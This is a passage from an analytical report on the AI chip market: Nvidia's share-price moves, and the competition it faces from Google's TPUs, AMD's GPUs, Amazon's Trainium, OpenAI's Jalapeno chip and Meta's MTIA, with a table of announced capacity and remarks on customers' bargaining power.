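Nvidia's share price doesn't show whether TPU sales threaten its dominance either, because the effect of TPUs can't be separated from that of other events. The shares fell about 4% in early trading after the first report of Meta's talks. They fell again in November 2026 because Huang resigned on November 12 over his personal conduct. According to Wheatley, they then rose more than 4% in late trading after the quarterly results. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), an automated summary, reports a later fall of about 13% and mentions an accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

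### AMD, Amazon and OpenAI's own chip

Nvidia's customers can also turn to AMD, whose GPUs are the closest substitute for Nvidia's. AMD's version of PyTorch accepts the device name "cuda", so many scripts run without changes. Epoch AI relies on estimates from 2024 that attribute most of AMD's AI chip sales to Meta and Microsoft. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement for 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if the two companies met certain targets. This was in effect a very large discount, which suggests that AMD struggled to win such a customer on the quality of its chips alone.

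Amazon's Trainium is more like a TPU. Amazon designed it for its own data centers and rents it to customers such as Anthropic. Much like TorchTPU, Amazon's TorchNeuron lets programmers run PyTorch on Trainium by naming the chip as the device and keeping most of their code. In a recent test of AI agents, Trainium3 also beat Nvidia's GB300 by more than Ironwood did. Google is therefore no longer the only company offering cheap inference and an easier move away from CUDA.

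OpenAI's Jalapeno chip could take sales from Nvidia without winning any outside customers, because OpenAI can design the chip for its own models and use it itself. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a plan with Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of such chips by the end of 2029. The chip already appears in SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, but 10 gigawatts is an ambitious target for a company's first chip.

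We can roughly compare these alternatives by the capacity that companies have announced.

| Chip | Who can use it | Announced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | Customers who rent, buy or lease | About 5 gigawatts, for Anthropic and Crux |
| AMD's GPUs | Customers who rent or buy | 12 gigawatts, for Meta and OpenAI |
| Jalapeno | OpenAI | 10 gigawatts |
| Meta's MTIA | Meta | More than 1 gigawatt |

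TPUs make up about 18% of these 28 gigawatts. The share would be lower if the table included Trainium, and higher if OpenAI and Oracle published the size of their TPU orders. The plans also run for different periods, and companies may never complete some of them. Given these gaps, a reasonable guess is that Google accounts for between a tenth and a third of the pressure on Nvidia from rival chips.

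Google's share is probably higher among customers who need chips to train the largest models. It has trained its own frontier models on TPUs for years, and Anthropic has done so as an outside customer. AMD's and OpenAI's chips have much less of a record in this kind of training. Amazon comes closest, but it mostly offers Trainium through its own cloud, while Google will now also install TPUs in customers' own data centers.

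How much bargaining power a customer gains from Google's TPU sales depends on its other options for chips. Meta can already threaten to buy more from AMD, so it would lose only part of its leverage if Google stopped selling TPUs. Anthropic would lose much more, because TPUs are a large part of its supply and it would have to turn to Amazon or Nvidia to replace them.
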